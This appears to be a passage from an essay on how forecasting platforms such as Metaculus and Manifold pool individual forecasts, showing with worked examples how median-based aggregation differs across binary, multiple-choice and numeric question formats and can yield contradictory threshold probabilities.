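On a binary question, Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus wants it to respond to big changes in opinion but not to outliers. In its worked example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. It would still be 60% if the lowest forecast were 1%.

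On a multiple-choice question, Metaculus takes the median probability for each option and rescales the medians to total 100%. On a numeric or date question, it averages the probabilities in people's distributions. The same forecasters can therefore produce very different group forecasts depending on the format.

The table shows how the pooled forecast differs between formats when we add a third forecaster, Fay, who has a median of 100 hours and a curve as wide as the others'. It ignores the extra weight on recent forecasts. The binary row comes from two questions, "More than 50 hours?" and "More than 200 hours?".

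| Format | Up to 50 hours | 50 to 200 hours | Over 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Multiple-choice (rounded) | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Two binary questions | 15% | 70% | 15% |

In the numeric format, each person contributes a third of the combined forecast. In the multiple-choice format, Fay's 70% on the middle bin is lost, because the other two give that bin less than 1% and the median is one of their forecasts. On both binary questions, Fay's forecast is the median, so it becomes the group forecast. A reader would conclude from the binary row alone that the group is fairly confident of a result near 100 hours, but from the multiple-choice row alone that it has almost ruled that out.

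Medians also hide the tails. Eli gives a 50% chance to more than 1,000 hours, so the numeric pool gives that outcome about 17%. On a binary question about passing 1,000 hours, the Community Prediction would be 0.1%, the lowest forecast that Metaculus accepts. A median of medians, like the one LEAP reported, loses even more information, because the group's figure of 100 hours would be the same if Dana, Eli and Fay had all said 100. Taking the median of every quantile wouldn't help, because it gives the same distribution as taking the median of the probabilities, as Taylor and Meng note.

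### Thresholds that contradict each other

If everyone answers every threshold question and is consistent, the medians are consistent too. The medians can be inconsistent when different people answer different questions, which Metaculus allows in a question group. Suppose Dana and Fay answer "More than 50 hours?" with 1% and 85%, and Eli and Fay answer "More than 200 hours?" with 99% and 15%. Nobody has contradicted themselves, but the medians are 43% and 57%. The crowd appears to think that more than 200 hours is likelier than more than 50, which implies a probability of −14% for the values in between.

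Prices can fall steadily from one threshold to the next and still imply a strange probability distribution. In February 2026, Manifold's traders gave a 65% chance to a horizon above 18 hours and 39% to one above 22, which puts 26% between 18 and 22 hours. They put only 14% between 14 and 18 hours and 12% between 22 and 30. They may have expected a result close to 20 hours. But the thresholds were one hour apart between 18 and 22 hours and at least two hours apart everywhere else, so the choice of thresholds may explain some of the peak, just as naming more companies in a question can affect its forecasts.

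A platform could repair these contradictions by fitting one smooth curve to all the threshold forecasts. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each threshold when different people forecast different thresholds. A numeric question avoids that decision because everyone who answers it gives a probability for every threshold.
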